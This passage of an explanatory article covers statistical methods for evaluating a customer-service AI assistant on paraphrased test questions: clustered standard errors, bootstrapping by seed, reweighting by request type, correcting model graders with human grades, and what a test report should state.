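The shop doesn't have to estimate *r* to get a correct margin. It can calculate a *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommends for any test with related groups of questions:

1. Score each answer 1 or 0 and subtract the overall accuracy from it.
2. Add up the differences within each seed.
3. Square each seed's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of paraphrases.

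In symbols, with *s*ᵢⱼ as the score on paraphrase *j* of seed *i*, *s̄* as the overall accuracy and *N* as the number of paraphrases,

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j (s_{ij}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

A seed with ten correct answers has a total of 10 − 9 = 1, and a seed with none has a total of −9. Over all 100 seeds, the squares of these totals add up to 72 × 1 + 14 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 6 × 16 + 5 × 81 = 576. The square root is 24, and dividing by 1,000 gives a standard error of 2.4 points and a margin of 4.7, as before. The five seeds with no correct answers contribute 405 of the 576, so much of the uncertainty comes from how many such requests the sample happened to include. The method also works if filtering has left some seeds with fewer paraphrases than others.

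Another method is to *bootstrap by seed*. A program draws 100 seeds at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the paraphrases of each seed it draws and calculates the accuracy. After 10,000 repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the accuracies. Drawing individual paraphrases instead would produce the misleading 1.9-point margin again. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that resamples whole groups this way.

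Both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few seeds. When Qiu bootstrapped tests of 100 maths problems by template, 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were too low in small simulated tests. Their Bayesian method, which gives each group its own accuracy, did much better, but the simulated data followed the model the method assumes.

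A simpler alternative is the *Wilson interval*, a formula for proportions that works better than the usual margin in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends it for single right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items and advises against the bootstrap in that case. The formula assumes independent questions, but the shop can use the effective sample size in place of the number of questions. For a score of 90% and a sample size of 156, the interval runs from 84.3% to 93.8%.

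To compare two assistants, the shop should subtract one's score from the other's on each paraphrase and apply the four steps to the differences. Much of the variation cancels out because both assistants find some requests hard. Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a lead of *δ*. For a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, it is

$$n=\frac{7.85\times\text{variance of the differences}}{\delta^2}$$

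If the two assistants' results differ on 10% of questions, detecting a three-point lead takes about 860 independent questions. If each seed has ten paraphrases and the differences between the assistants have a correlation of 0.6 within a seed, the test needs about 550 seeds.

### Reweighting by type of request

Even a correct margin of error doesn't account for a difference between the mix of requests in the test and the mix customers send. Suppose half the paraphrases are about delivery, where the assistant is 95% accurate, and half are about refunds, where it is 60% accurate. The test score is 77.5%. If four fifths of customers' inquiries are about refunds and the rest are about delivery, the expected accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67%.

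The shop can correct the mix by weighting each type's accuracy by its share of real traffic:

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_t w_t\,a_t$$

Reweighting makes the score less precise. With 50 seeds of each type, ten paraphrases per seed and an *r* of 0.6, the even average has a margin of error of 5.9 points. The reweighted score has a margin of 8.7 points, because the 50 refund seeds carry four fifths of the weight. Choosing 80 refund seeds and 20 delivery seeds from the start would lower the margin to 7.0 points.

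The weights are uncertain too. If the four-fifths share comes from a random sample of 100 inquiries, its margin of error is 7.8 points. The two types differ in accuracy by 35 points, so this error alone could move the score by 2.7 points either way.

Reweighting can't correct unrealistic wording within a type. If every refund paraphrase is a tidy sentence and half of customers send fragments, giving refunds more weight only makes the tidy sentences count for more. Reweighting by category also wouldn't have closed the gap that Kucia and Gawlik found between document-derived and real questions, because the gap persisted after they controlled for category.

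Reweighting also can't supply results for inquiry types that have no seeds. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) states the mathematical condition that the sampled data must cover everything in the population of interest. Without new seeds, the shop can at best calculate a range. If 10% of inquiries belong to types without seeds and the assistant is 67% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy lies between 60.3% and 70.3%.

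### Comparing each real inquiry with its paraphrases

A small sample of real inquiries can show whether rewording changes the score. The shop runs the assistant on each real inquiry and on its paraphrases, then subtracts the paraphrases' average score from the original's score. The average of these differences estimates the bias that rewording introduces for this assistant and this generator.

Suppose the assistant answers 84% of 100 real inquiries correctly but 90% of their paraphrases, a difference of −6 points. If the differences between each inquiry and its paraphrases have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 2.5 and the 95% interval runs from about −11 to −1, so the paraphrases are probably easier than the originals. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated requests would have widened the margin of error from 4.9 points to 8.6, too wide to detect the difference.

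The shop could then subtract six points from the score on other paraphrases that the same generator wrote from similar seeds. But if the 100 inquiries are a random sample of what customers send, the shop should report the 84%, which is a fair estimate of accuracy. Adding the paraphrases narrows the margin of error by only a point or so, too little to justify a six-point bias. The correction is more useful when the seeds come from one channel, such as email, and the shop can collect only a few messages from the channel where the assistant will run.

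### Comparing paraphrases with duplicate tickets

The paired comparison uses only one customer's wording of each request. To see how much wording varies between customers, the shop can compare tickets that human agents resolved with the same help article. Before comparing them, a person has to separate requests that share an article but need different answers, such as the two about returning boots, because treating them as the same request would exaggerate the variety of real wording.

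The shop then takes ten messages about one request and compares them with ten paraphrases of an eleventh. The groups must be the same size, because a larger group nearly always contains more variety. Here are invented results for missing parcels:

| | Ten customers' messages | Ten paraphrases of another message |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest message | 3 and 61 words | 8 and 19 words |
| Different words for the parcel | 5 | 2 |
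| Different articles in the top five results | 14 | 7 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 10 |

One request is too little evidence, so the shop should repeat the comparison for perhaps 20 common requests. If the paraphrases are consistently less varied than customers' messages, it can use several seeds per request or change the prompt. It can also calculate *r* for both groups. A correlation of 0.3 among customers' messages and 0.6 among paraphrases would be a sign that the paraphrases are too similar. Only common requests have enough duplicates for this check, so the shop would have to assume that the generator handles rare ones similarly.

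### Correcting a model grader

With 1,000 or more answers to grade, most teams use a language model as the grader. *Prediction-powered inference* combines its grades on many answers with human grades on a few. The simplest version subtracts the grader's average error from its average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

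Here *p̂* is the share of the large set that the model marks correct, and *k* is the number of answers in the human-graded set. For answer *j*, the model's grade is *Ŷ*ⱼ and the person's grade is *Y*ⱼ, each 1 or 0.

Suppose the grading model passes 88% of 2,000 answers, each to a different seed. People and the model both grade another 200. The model passes 14 answers that people fail and fails two that people pass, so it overstates the pass rate by 12/200, or 6 points. The corrected score is 82%, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of 5.3 points. If the 2,000 answers included several per seed, the shop would need to account for the grouping here as well.

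In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) applied this method to retrieval-augmented assistants. They first had a model write questions and answers from the documents, including deliberately wrong answers, and used these to train three small graders. One judges whether the passage is relevant to the question, another whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and the third whether the answer is relevant to the question. They then scored the assistant with these graders and used human grades to correct the scores. Because the generated questions were used to train the graders, they didn't have to match customers' questions as closely as test questions do.

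Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the method with 25 to 400 human grades and concluded that it needs at least about 150. On ten existing systems and public question sets, the 95% intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for passage relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, and they contained the true value more than 95% of the time.

Arawjo suggests that a model grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4. At that level, its scores increase the value of the human grades by about half. The team also has to choose the human-graded answers at random, because a correction based on answers that look doubtful will be wrong for the rest.

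*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search scores, where people judge individual documents but each score is calculated for a whole query.

Reusing old human grades can also cause errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that the correction is biased if the share of correct answers differs between the human-graded set and the test set. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the shop has human grades only for an old assistant that was right 75% of the time. The grader's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out on that assistant's answers, so the correction is zero. If a new assistant is right 90% of the time, the grader passes 84% of its answers, and the corrected estimate is still 84%.

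Lee and colleagues instead use the grader's pass rates on correct and wrong answers:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-\text{pass rate on wrong answers}}{\text{pass rate on correct answers}-\text{pass rate on wrong answers}}$$

For the new assistant this gives (0.84 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 90%, provided that the grader's pass rates haven't changed.

#### Why this doesn't correct the questions

All of these corrections estimate how people would grade the assistant's answers to the test questions. If the corrected score on paraphrases is 82% but the assistant would answer only 70% of customers' inquiries correctly, more human grades will narrow the margin of error around 82% without moving the estimate towards 70%. Human grades on real inquiries don't fix this if the shop uses them only to measure the grader's errors, because the large set still consists of paraphrases.

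The large set must also be made up of real inquiries if the shop wants to estimate accuracy on customers' inquiries. After launch, the shop could have the model grade several thousand randomly chosen conversations and have people grade 200 of them. The same formula would then estimate accuracy with customers directly.

### What 50 to 100 real inquiries can show before launch

Kucia and Gawlik recommended collecting 50 to 100 real inquiries before launch, mainly to compare topics, length and answerability, which takes little or no labelling. If the shop also labels the inquiries, it can estimate accuracy. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, assuming each inquiry comes from a different person.

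| Share answered correctly | 50 inquiries | 100 inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% to 63% | 40% to 60% |
| 80% | 67% to 89% | 71% to 87% |
| 90% | 79% to 96% | 83% to 94% |

A sample of this size is easily large enough to detect a gap like the 29 to 37 points in the student chatbot study. It is too small to show whether an assistant meets a 90% launch requirement, because an assistant with a true accuracy of 83% could also answer 90 out of 100 inquiries correctly. Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within three points takes about 384 inquiries.

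The sample is also too small for most comparisons between assistants. If two assistants' results differ on ten of the 100 inquiries, one assistant must do better on at least nine of those for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

The sample for search scores may be even smaller. About half the students' questions had no usable source, and at that rate only about 50 of 100 inquiries could be used to measure Hit@5. Like paraphrases of one seed, several questions from one person also add less information than the same number of independent questions.

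The proposal is therefore a sensible minimum for finding large problems, but not for deciding a close case. The inquiries also need to be a random sample. Hong and colleagues sorted the questions in the support bot's logs into 72 groups of similar ones and took five representative questions from each, then added 333 at random from the rest and weighted the results. The representative questions cover many topics with little work, but they may leave out oddly worded questions, which a random selection would include in proportion to how common they are.

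### What a test report should state

"90% on 1,000 questions" could describe 1,000 customers' inquiries or ten rewordings of 100 emails. Miller recommends giving the number of groups alongside the number of questions, together with the clustered standard error. For a paraphrased test, the reader also needs to know where the seeds came from and how the assistant did on the original messages. The shop's report might contain these entries:

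| Fact to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What the score covers | Answerable customer emails in English |
| Source of the seeds | 100 emails chosen at random from May; the team dropped 43 others that no help article answers |
| How the team made the paraphrases | Two models, temperature 1, prompt version 3; ten per seed after filtering |
| Validity | A person checked 200 paraphrases and found 6 with the wrong label |
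| Score and precision | 90%, with a 95% margin of 4.7 points calculated by seed; effective sample size 156 |
| Score on the unchanged seeds | 84% |
| Mix of requests | Accuracy for each type, its share of May's emails, and any types without seeds |
| Unanswerable inquiries | 30% of the emails sampled; the assistant correctly declined 17 of the 43 |
| Grading | Model B, corrected with human grades on 200 random answers |
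| Use during development | Developers had not seen these seeds or their paraphrases |
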